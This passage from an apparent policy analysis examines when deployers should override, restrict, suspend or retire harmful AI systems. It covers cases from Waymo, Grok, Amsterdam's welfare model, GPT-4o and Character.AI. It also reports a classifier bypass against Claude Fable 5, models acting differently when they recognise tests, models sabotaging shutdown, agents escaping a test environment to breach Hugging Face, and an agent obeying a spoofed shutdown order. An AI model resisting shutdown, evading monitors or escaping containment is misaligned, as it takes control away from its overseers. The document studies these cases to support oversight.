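Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is limited evidence, because citations depend on someone catching the car and issuing a ticket. When Waymo filed its recall, it knew of only 12 citations related to the fault, fewer than the incidents that Austin's schools alone had documented. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Better evidence would be the number of stopped school buses the cars met in term time and the share they passed. By the rule of three, 3,000 correct stops in a row would support a failure rate below one in a thousand.

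The query is an investigation, and NHTSA has not found that the remedy was inadequate. But under the definition of persistent harm used here, the 12 January incident would already count against the repair if the level for passing a loading school bus were one incident, as most people would set it.

### Grok's sexualised images

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it produced many such images of women and children. On 9 January 2026, X limited image requests made in public posts to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that it had blocked all users from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

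Nine Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and of one another, telling it that the people shown had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests. On 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43. The share fell from 82% to 67%, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Even if the fall was real, the safeguard still failed about two times in three, so it had not worked.

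The repair was only partial, because Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing the images but the chatbot still made them in private. Branch notes that Elon Musk had said xAI would fix any such bug immediately. Anyone who checked only the public posts, where the scandal had begun, would have concluded that xAI had done so.

Regulators acted while the repair was in dispute. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Malaysia blocked Grok on 11 January and restored access on 23 January, after accepting X's additional safeguards. The Reuters requests that succeeded a few days later came from the United States and Britain, so they do not prove that Malaysia was wrong to restore access. They are still a reason for a regulator to run its own tests before lifting a ban.

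Branch reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of such images of minors, and that Arizona's attorney general opened an investigation. The EU later banned systems that lack adequate safeguards against producing such images.

### Smart Check and harm that moves

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model is the best-documented case of a repair that moved harm from some people to others. The city developed *Smart Check* to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can check bank statements and visit homes, which burdens people who have done nothing wrong. The model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, none of them nationality or gender, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

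The city tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later analysed the results and found that non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

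Whether a model passes such a test depends on the measure. Lighthouse calculated several for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of innocent applicants that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

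Dutch applicants had the worse result on the last measure. The city openly chose the second measure to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly, which is a defensible choice. But if the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, no model that makes mistakes can be equal on every measure, so a repair aimed at one will tend to worsen another.

Engineers repaired the model by *reweighting* its training data. Among past applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the reverse for applications that had not needed investigation. After retraining, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags. Before the pilot, the city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive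 characteristics.

From June to August 2023 the city used the repaired model on every incoming application. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was hardly better than staff at finding applications with real problems. The city shelved it in late November 2023.

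It is still uncertain why the bias reversed. The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city could have corrected that with a higher threshold, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. This is partly because the model replaced the old process during the pilot, which left the city with nothing to compare it with. Keeping a random tenth of applications under the old process would have helped.

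The analysis also has limits. The city ran Lighthouse's tests itself for privacy reasons and returned only totals, and it could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, the city's internal reports largely agree with the findings.

Before the pilot, the reweighting had already widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which it was never meant to affect. Checking other groups then would have raised doubts about the repair. Amsterdam otherwise did much of what a careful deployer should. It set a measure, watched live use for a fixed period and stopped within three months of the pilot's end.

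### Amazon and faults that repair cannot reach

Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It had learned from ten years of hiring in which most of the people hired were men. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) retells the case from Jeffrey Dastin's 2018 reporting.

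According to Dastin, Amazon made the tool neutral towards those terms but could not rule out that it would disadvantage women in other ways. The company gave up after deciding that it could not reliably correct the bias. This is the fourth finding, because the tool's task was to find people like those Amazon had hired before, and gender shows up in hobbies, choice of words and career history as well as in the word "women's", so removing one sign leaves the others.

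The evidence is limited, however. Amazon published no error rates or account of its tests, and nobody outside the company audited the tool. Frimpong adds that recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely solely on them, and that a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. Perhaps a better repair existed and Amazon did not think it worth the money.

The employer whose hiring tool rejects people who have been ill is in a similar position. The provider removed career gaps from the tool's inputs, and the tool used short jobs instead. If removing short jobs leads it to use a third sign of illness, the likely cause is the record of past decisions it learned from. One way to check is to see whether a simple model can predict an applicant's history of illness from the remaining information. If it can, the tool could use that information in the same way, and deleting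 one item at a time is unlikely to end the harm.

### Why repairs to language models are hard to verify

Testers have to infer from examples whether a repair has changed a language model's behaviour in general, and those examples can mislead them. An engineer who corrects a line of ordinary software can often show that the fault is gone, but no single line makes a language model misstate a deadline. Retraining adjusts billions of numbers at once, and adding an instruction only makes some answers more likely.

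The repair may cover only the wording it was tested on. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2025), Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that refusal training can have this problem. They took harmful requests that models had learned to refuse and asked instead how people used to do those things. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the requests in their original wording, and with 88% when they tried up to 20 rewrites of each.

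Some of that increase comes from allowing 20 attempts, but a determined user can make that many too. In the study, training on past-tense examples closed this gap. That is encouraging, but the developer had to know about the wording first. Tenants do not attack the chatbot, but they phrase things in ways that no tester imagined.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use across 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts for governments, found that it had become more common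 for models to make this distinction.

Recognition matters only if it changes behaviour, and there is evidence that it does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to train models not to take *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding a mistake. In one model, o3, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests the training had not used, which is an excellent repair by the standards of this section.

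But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, models that believed they were being tested took fewer covert actions, and those without that belief took more. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from recognising the tests, nor could they say how large that part was.

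A charity's chatbot can do better in tests than with real users even if it isn't deceptive. Testers write tidy messages with complete sentences and one question each, while a frightened tenant might paste in half a letter and add a line about a sick child. The model may answer the testers better simply because their messages resemble the examples in its training.

The best defence is to test the repaired chatbot on real conversations. The charity can remove names from past conversations, replay them through the chatbot and have advisers grade the answers. The same advisers can grade a sample of live answers, so that the charity can compare the two error rates. If the chatbot makes serious errors in 0.1% of test cases and 0.6% of live ones, the test understates how often tenants get seriously wrong answers, and the charity should go by the live figure even if no one can explain the difference.

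### How many attempts are reasonable

No law or standard sets how many failed repairs to allow for AI systems in general, but a simple calculation shows why the number should be small. Suppose that, before any repair, there is a 50% chance that the provider can repair the chatbot's fault, and that each attempt at a repairable fault has a 60% chance of working. Each failure makes it more likely that the provider can't repair the fault. Suppose also that each failed repair leads to 27 dangerous answers before the charity detects the failure, as in the worked example of the sequential test.

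| Failed repairs so far | Chance that the fault is repairable | Chance that the next repair works | Dangerous answers for each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 63 |
| 1 | 29% | 17% | 131 |
| 2 | 14% | 8% | 299 |
| 3 | 6% | 4% | 721 |

The last column divides the expected number of dangerous answers by the chance of success. The starting figures are invented. A more optimistic charity would get a gentler decline in the chance of success, but each failed repair would still lower it, and each new attempt would expose the people who use the system to more dangerous answers.

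More severe harm should mean fewer repair attempts, because each failed attempt does more damage while the odds of success stay the same. Sixty-three confusing answers about opening hours may be acceptable in exchange for a working chatbot, but putting sixty-three tenants at risk of losing their homes is not. For minor, easily reversed harm, three attempts in live use seem reasonable. For serious harm, the table supports at most two, and one is better if the charity has another way to advise tenants. If a failure could kill someone, the system should be off, or barred from the dangerous situation, even during the first attempt.

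The strongest objection to limiting the number of repair attempts is that attempts differ. Engineers learn from failure, and a third repair based on a real diagnosis may have a better chance than a first one that was a guess. Waymo's remote assistance problem, for instance, has an obvious remedy unrelated to the November software. A limit could make a deployer give up just as the provider finds the cause.

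Before another repair attempt, the deployer can ask the provider for evidence that it understands the fault. The provider should predict which questions in a new set the unrepaired chatbot will get wrong. If it predicts well, it probably understands the fault, and another attempt is worth allowing as long as the system is kept away from the people it could hurt. If its predictions are no better than chance, the next repair would be another guess.

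## Choosing between override, restriction, suspension and retirement

When a repair fails, the deployer can stop the harm in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the system they turn off. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe, as they would apply to the housing charity's chatbot.

| Response | Harm it stops | What keeps running | Speed | Cost to the people who depend on the system |
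|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The single wrong answer that an adviser catches | Everything, including the fault | Minutes, if somebody is watching | Slower answers |
| Restriction | Harm in the barred function, place or user group | All other uses | Hours if the barrier exists, weeks if engineers must build it | Some people lose the service and others keep it |
| Rollback | Harm that a recent change introduced | The whole service, with the older version's faults | Hours or days, if the provider kept the older version | Loss of later improvements, including security fixes |
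| Suspension | All harm from new answers | Nothing, though staff, data and contract stay in place | Minutes or hours | Everyone needs the fallback, often for an unknown time |
| Retirement | All future harm from the system | Nothing, though its past advice may still do damage | Weeks or months to do properly | Permanent loss, and the work of moving to something else |

The order can change from case to case. Going back to last week's version may be less disruptive for tenants than losing a function they use every day. A deployer can also combine the steps, for instance by suspending a system today and restoring part of it next week.

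Restrictions can also depend on conditions such as the weather. NHTSA records that by 20 April 2026 Waymo had tightened the weather limits on its robotaxis while it worked on a permanent remedy. In May, during extreme weather and after some cars had driven into flooded areas, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, according to SFist (2026). A weather limit protects people only if the company recognises dangerous weather in time, whereas suspending service across a city doesn't require it to know which streets are flooded.

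### The limits of human override

An override works only if a person sees the output before it does damage and recognizes that it is wrong. If an adviser spent three minutes checking each of the chatbot's 2,000 weekly conversations, that would take 100 hours a week, nearly three full-time jobs. Checking only the 300 conversations about eviction notices would take 15 hours. But if advisers missed a third of the errors, three of the nine seriously wrong answers each week would still reach tenants.

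Override works even less well against the hiring tool that rejects people who have been ill. A recruiter who sees only the applications the tool has passed can't override its rejections. Even a recruiter who read the rejected applications might find each rejection defensible.

The policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, and that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. The human can also cause the error, as when a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the state let the driverless car company Pony.ai resume testing after a crash only with a safety driver in the car, but it also suspended the company's permit over problems with its drivers.

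People may fail to press a stop button even when it is marked and the hazard is obvious. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where an escalator trapped a man by his clothing. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The riders didn't need permission to press the button. An adviser who only suspects that a chatbot is wrong, and who may have to justify interrupting it, has less reason to act.

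Override is therefore best for rare errors that a competent person can spot, or as a stopgap while the deployer prepares a stronger measure. If advisers override the same kind of answer every week, the charity should restrict the function that produces it.

### Tests for choosing

The deployer should tolerate less doubt when the harm is severe or hard to reverse. If a tenant has to wait an extra day for advice about a parking permit, the charity can leave the chatbot on while it investigates. But a tenant who loses a home often can't recover, so for that kind of harm the charity should act first and investigate afterwards.

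The deployer then needs to know whether the harm is confined to one use. Error rates by topic, place and user group can show this if reviewers have also checked the other uses. If they have read only conversations about eviction notices, they will find errors only there.

Sometimes a harm occurs in only one use of a system, but nobody can separate that use from the others. The charity can remove a button labelled "Eviction notices", but a tenant may start by asking about rent and mention the notice in the third message. A barrier therefore needs to be tested on real cases, including those where people get round it by accident. The employer can't restrict the hiring tool this way, because exempting people who have been ill would require asking every applicant about their health.

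The deployer should compare the AI system with the fallback people would actually get, which may be a telephone queue or nothing, rather than with an ideal adviser who always answers. A poor fallback is a reason to restrict the system rather than suspend it, because restriction lets the deployer reserve its few advisers for the most dangerous cases.

Suspension is a temporary measure that makes sense when the provider can probably fix the fault, and past repairs are evidence of whether it can. If two well-tested repairs have failed to stop serious harm, the deployer has little reason to expect another to work and should consider permanently ending the affected use.

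These tests can conflict, most often when the harm is severe and the fallback is bad. Whether the dangerous use continues should then depend on how severe the harm is, and how many of the system's other uses continue should depend on how good the fallback is.

### When to skip a milder step

A deployer does not have to try each response in turn. It should skip a milder step if one more failure could cause an irreversible injury, or if the step relies on the part of the system that is broken. For example, if a chatbot misreads eviction notices, asking it to recognise them and refuse to discuss them is a poor restriction. The deployer should also avoid rolling back to a version with a security hole.

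A severe first step can be proportionate, because proportion depends on both the harm a step prevents and the harm it causes. A mild step that prevents almost no harm can't be justified by its mildness. The usual objection that a severe first step is disproportionate is stronger against retirement, because suspension stops new harm just as quickly and leaves time to examine the evidence. There is therefore seldom a reason to retire a system immediately after a failed repair.

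### Waymo on California's freeways

After repairs had failed, California's restriction on Waymo stopped one use of the system and left the rest running. On six occasions in April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Their software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

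Waymo paused freeway driving again and wrote an update that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the cars near them. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

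The harm came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

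Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates these two events to 5 and 6 November. But the Burlingame closure more likely happened on 9 November, based on the recall documents, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places both events in the previous week.

#### The order and its conditions

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. Rules adopted in April let the DMV limit where a company's fleet may drive, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering zones where people were working. In explaining the decision, it stressed that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and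 corrective actions.

To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. The DMV will review the evidence and decide, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). As in the Cruise case, the burden of proof is on the company. However, the published conditions contain no figure for how often the cars must respond correctly, and the DMV has given no timeline.

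Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and that the company was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. It also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, which the order did not require. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. City service continued, with more than half a million trips a week. Some riders now face longer journeys. During the May pause, SFist pointed out that people could not take a Waymo to San Francisco's airport by freeway over a holiday weekend.

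#### Whether the restriction fits the harm

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that is right, suspending the whole service could cause more injuries, because many riders would switch to cars driven by people. The figures are a much weaker argument against the freeway order, because an average over all driving can be excellent even if the cars are dangerous on the rare stretches where road workers are present.

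Waymo can easily keep its cars off freeways because it controls their routes, but the fault may not be confined to freeways. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision, and Waymo had completed the update for it on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In both situations, temporary instructions replace the normal rules of the road. Lower speeds in cities make it reasonable to keep the city service running, but the DMV should check whether the cars also enter closed lanes on city streets.

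The restriction also came late. Waymo kept its cars on freeways through eight incidents after a repair meant to prevent them. A rule requiring a pause after the second post-repair incident would have taken the cars off freeways before 9 November.

On 30 November, Waymo still had no final fix for the closed-lane fault. The recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and the interim remedy was to keep them off freeways. There appears to be no public report since then that the DMV has lifted its order.

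### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US order of June 2026 against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was aimed at foreign nationals, but everyone lost access because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, but gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies. The two were the same model, but in Fable 5, *classifiers* (programs that sort requests by content) sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

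The order came from the Commerce Department and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026).

The government cited national security and a demonstrated way around the safeguards. It published neither the directive nor a specific security finding, so we have to infer part of its case. If people could get past Fable 5's classifiers, they could obtain abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. Help with a cyberattack or a weapon may cause irreversible damage, which is a good reason to act before anyone is harmed.

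Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It called the order disproportionate and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt all deployments of the most advanced models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

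The lack of proven harm is a weak objection to a precaution against catastrophe. Anthropic's point about other models is stronger, because withdrawing one product removes little risk if people can get the same help elsewhere. Outsiders can't settle that point without the government's evidence. Restricting access by nationality is also hard to defend on safety grounds alone, since Americans can misuse a model too, although export controls commonly distinguish people by nationality.

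After Anthropic trained a classifier against the bypass, it restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide 19 days after the directive. Perez regards this as a structured return based on evidence, a step that laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. However, the evidence concerned one known bypass, and another method might still have worked.

Neither of the obvious restrictions worked for Anthropic. The bypass defeated the separation by function, and the company could not separate users by nationality. Waymo could obey an order about freeways and keep its city service because it controlled where its cars went. Anthropic's case shows why a provider should test its means of separation before it needs them, although it was not a case of persistent harm, as no repair had failed.

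### GPT-4o, first rolled back and then retired

OpenAI has used both rollback and retirement on GPT-4o, a model that powered its chatbot ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when this could harm them. OpenAI acknowledged that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April it changed the model's instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

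Rollback suited this fault because a recent change had caused it and OpenAI still had the earlier version. Users kept the service and lost only an update that was a few days old.

But the earlier version may not have been safe. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that GPT-4o encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the allegation is right, rolling back the update could not have removed the harm, because he died two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing it.

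Retirement was much harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained so strongly that it restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it had used their feedback to improve its newer models. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

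Thousands of users signed petitions against retiring GPT-4o. Some described it as a friend or partner, while others relied on it for writing or daily routines and found its successors colder. Many objected to the two weeks' notice because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement.

These objections are good evidence of what users lose when a model is retired, but they don't show that this one was safe. Some of the people a sycophantic chatbot harms most may be strongly attached to it. Attached users also need more help with the change than people who can switch models without noticing, and two weeks is very little time to provide it.

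OpenAI cited low use and better successors as its reasons for retiring GPT-4o, not a finding that the model was unsafe, so the case is weak evidence about how companies respond to persistent harm. It does suggest that retirement is easier once a replacement exists. A provider can wait for a replacement if the old system is merely outdated, but if the system is injuring people, the provider should suspend or restrict it in the meantime.

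### Character.AI and users under 18

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. The company later introduced a separate model for teenagers and tools for parents, but more families sued. On 29 October 2025 it announced it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November.

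Until then, it limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and gradually reduced the limit. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters, and adults kept the full service. Reducing the limit gradually exposed teenagers to a possible danger for several more weeks. The reason for accepting this was that a sudden end might distress users who had come to rely on a character. It might have been better to stop the riskiest conversations at once and offer human support during the change.

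The restriction was broader than another filter would have been, which suits a harm that is irreversible and hard to detect in any single message. It depends on knowing who is under 18, so the company added checks that estimate users' ages. If these checks mistake a 15-year-old for an adult, the teenager may escape the ban and also lose the protections of the teenage model. The company should therefore measure how many minors it misclassifies, not just how many accounts it has restricted. The ban also does not protect vulnerable adults, so it would not be enough if age turned out to be a poor guide to who is at risk.

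### A decision about the housing chatbot

The charity's two repairs have failed. The chatbot still gives about nine seriously wrong answers a week, all in the 300 conversations about eviction notices, so its error rate in those conversations is 3%. The provider proposes a third repair but can't predict which new questions the chatbot will get wrong. Suppose also that the charity's advisers can handle 500 conversations a week, with a serious error rate of 0.2%.

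The harm is severe and often irreversible, so the chatbot should not keep answering questions about notices while the charity decides what to do. Override would take 15 hours a week and still miss some errors. Rollback won't help, because the version before the repairs gave the same wrong deadline. Reviewers have checked the other 1,700 conversations and found no serious errors, which makes restriction attractive if the charity can separate those conversations from the ones about notices.

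It has no barrier yet, so it should suspend the whole chatbot today. The advisers should take questions about notices first. About 1,500 of the 2,000 weekly conversations will go unanswered. That is tolerable for a few days, but a suspension lasting months would leave many people without help.

During those days the charity can build a simple barrier outside the chatbot. Before the conversation starts, a form asks whether the tenant has received a letter from a landlord or court and sends anyone who answers "yes" or "not sure" to an adviser. A separate check scans later messages and uploaded documents for notices. The charity then tests both on 100 varied past conversations about notices and has some tenants try the form. If the barrier misses at most one of the 100, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 5%.

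| Choice | Seriously wrong answers about notices each week | Conversations with no answer each week |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the chatbot on | 9 | 0 |
| Suspend the whole chatbot | 0.6 | 1,500 |
| Restrict it, with a barrier that misses 5% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Restrict it, with a barrier that misses 30% | 3.1 | 0 |

In the third row, 15 tenants a week get past the barrier, and the chatbot misleads about 0.45 of them on average. Advisers make about 0.57 serious errors with the other 285. Full suspension would prevent roughly one more serious error every two or three weeks, but it would leave 1,500 conversations a week unanswered. Some of the tenants in those conversations could lose money or a home without advice, so restriction is the better choice.

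The charity should therefore permanently retire the chatbot's advice on eviction notices and restore its other functions once the barrier passes its test. If the barrier misses 30%, the whole chatbot should stay off until the charity has a better barrier. The provider can keep working on the fault outside live use, but even if a third repair looks promising, the charity would have to assess it as a new system before reopening the retired function.

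## Shutting the system down, and what is owed afterwards

The charity has decided to suspend its whole chatbot today and permanently end the chatbot's advice on eviction notices. A careless shutdown could leave tenants without help, destroy the evidence of what went wrong, or leave a copy of the chatbot running on a partner's website.

### The shutdown in order

Statements 40 to 42 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) set out one of the more detailed published procedures for shutting down an AI system. The agency wrote them for any system at the end of its life. The steps below cover the same topics, in an order that suits a system that is harming people.

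1. Confirm who has authority. The person named in the charity's policy gives the order in writing and records the time. Technical staff check that the order is genuine, for example by calling back on a number they already have.
2. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the logs, instructions, filters and settings, and the provider keeps the exact version of the model. If copying would take hours and the harm is severe, they stop the system first and forbid anyone to delete anything.
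3. Start the fallback. Advisers open the telephone line before the chatbot goes off, and take questions about eviction notices first.
4. Stop new decisions. Staff switch the chatbot off at the server. Removing its button from the website is not enough, because a tenant with the page already open could go on using it.
5. Deal with pending decisions. Tenants in the middle of a conversation get a message with the advisers' number. If an employer stops a hiring tool halfway through a vacancy, a person should judge all the applicants again, including those the tool passed, so that everyone faces the same standard.
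6. Remove access and copies. Staff cancel passwords and digital keys, and look for test versions and copies on partners' websites. During a suspension they only block access. Deletion has to wait until the system is retired and any claims and investigations are over.
7. Notify users, partners, the provider and any authority with a right to know. Some of this may have to begin alongside step 4, since the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to report a suspension "without undue delay".
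8. Verify that the system has stopped. Someone who did not carry out the shutdown sends test questions from outside, tries the cancelled keys, and checks the logs and the provider's bill for later use.

Statement 40 requires an agency to plan most of this. The plan must identify which components the agency will shut down or reuse, and why. The agency must also work out which services depend on the system, and tell the people affected about the schedule and the alternatives. Under statement 41, the agency must keep its compliance records, disable the computing resources dedicated to the system, and securely decommission or repurpose them. Statement 42 requires final documentation, including a report to stakeholders and the lessons learnt.

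Although these statements use the word "must", GovTech Review's *DTA releases new AI technical standard* describes agencies as only "encouraged" to apply the standard. The standard's explanatory notes are mostly optional. But an agency that adopts the standard remains accountable for meeting it even if an outside company built the system, according to the Digital Transformation Agency.

The procedure has two gaps when it is applied to a harmful system. The first is that it may not preserve the evidence. The notes to statement 41 describe wiping servers and leaving no data in the cloud, and the duty to keep records does not expressly cover the model. An agency could keep all its paperwork but delete the only version of the model that could show why someone was rejected.

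The second gap concerns the people already harmed, because nothing in the three statements requires an agency to review the system's past decisions. The notes to statement 40 list employees, partners and users as the affected parties, which leaves out a rejected job applicant. An agency could at least review those decisions if it had followed the standard's earlier advice on monitoring, which includes tracing how people use the system's outputs and giving them a way to contest the results.

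### Why an agent may not stop at one switch

An *agent* is an AI system that acts through other software. Suppose the charity also had one that emailed landlords and filed court forms for tenants. Perez points out that the model only produces a request, like "send this email", and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries it out. People can therefore stop the agent by cancelling a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

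The difficulty is that several programs do this work and different organisations control them. Perez argues that the law should require a capacity to stop at several sites, because a stop at one may leave the activity running at another. For the charity's agent, the main sites would be these:

| Where to stop the agent | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's developer | The agent, if its software switches to another model |
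| The program that runs the model | The provider or the deployer | Scheduled tasks, and other copies of the program |
| Passwords, keys and permissions | The deployer, or the service that issued them | Sessions that remain valid until they expire |
| Connections to tools | The provider or the tool's maker | Actions through other tools |
| Outside services, such as the court's website | Their operators | The agent's work everywhere else |
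| Computers and cloud accounts | The cloud company or the deployer | Copies running on other machines |

The charity could give the order to stop but would need at least three other organisations to carry it out completely. It should get their emergency contacts and test the arrangement before it puts the agent to work.

The organisation that an agent harms is sometimes the first one able to stop it. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

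An agent may also resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even though the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when this was one of the system's standing instructions. These situations were artificial, and models resisted in about 16% of runs in a more realistic set. Even that rate is far too high for a charity to rely on asking the agent to stop, so the controls have to be where the agent can't change them.

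An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by obeying a shutdown order from someone with no authority to give it. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. It did so, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. The first step above therefore includes checking that the order is genuine.

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. The landlord still has the email and the court still has the form. The charity therefore needs a list of the agent's completed actions so that staff can withdraw the forms and send corrections, and it should copy that list before cleaning up the system. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's addendum on agents, an agency shuts down each agent's processes and memory and removes or repurposes its tools and logs. The duty to retain records still applies,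 but a technician working from the addendum alone could delete the only record of what the agent did.

### OpenAI's central halt

A company that controls the whole system can build something closer to a single switch. In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system that tracks and stops the work of models in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

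凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism. Another model monitors the reasoning and actions of the models in training. If it detects a problem, it can raise an alarm or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and rejects the request. The delay can be up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them each time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

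If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software blocks all requests until Control Room is working again. Engineers call this *failing closed*. This approach suits research, where an unnecessary stop mainly wastes time and money. A public advice line that failed closed would need a backup available at all hours.

OpenAI connects all its research with models to the system, including training, evaluation and data processing. 凤凰网 reports that the default refusal covers every research job on OpenAI's most advanced models, and that OpenAI is extending it to the rest. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking its public services offline, so the charity could not assume that a chatbot built on an OpenAI model would stop in 35 seconds.

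The figure also leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. If that takes ten minutes, the total delay is ten minutes and 35 seconds. An agent that took one action a second could complete 35 more actions after the decision, and Control Room would not undo them.

### What remains after the system is gone

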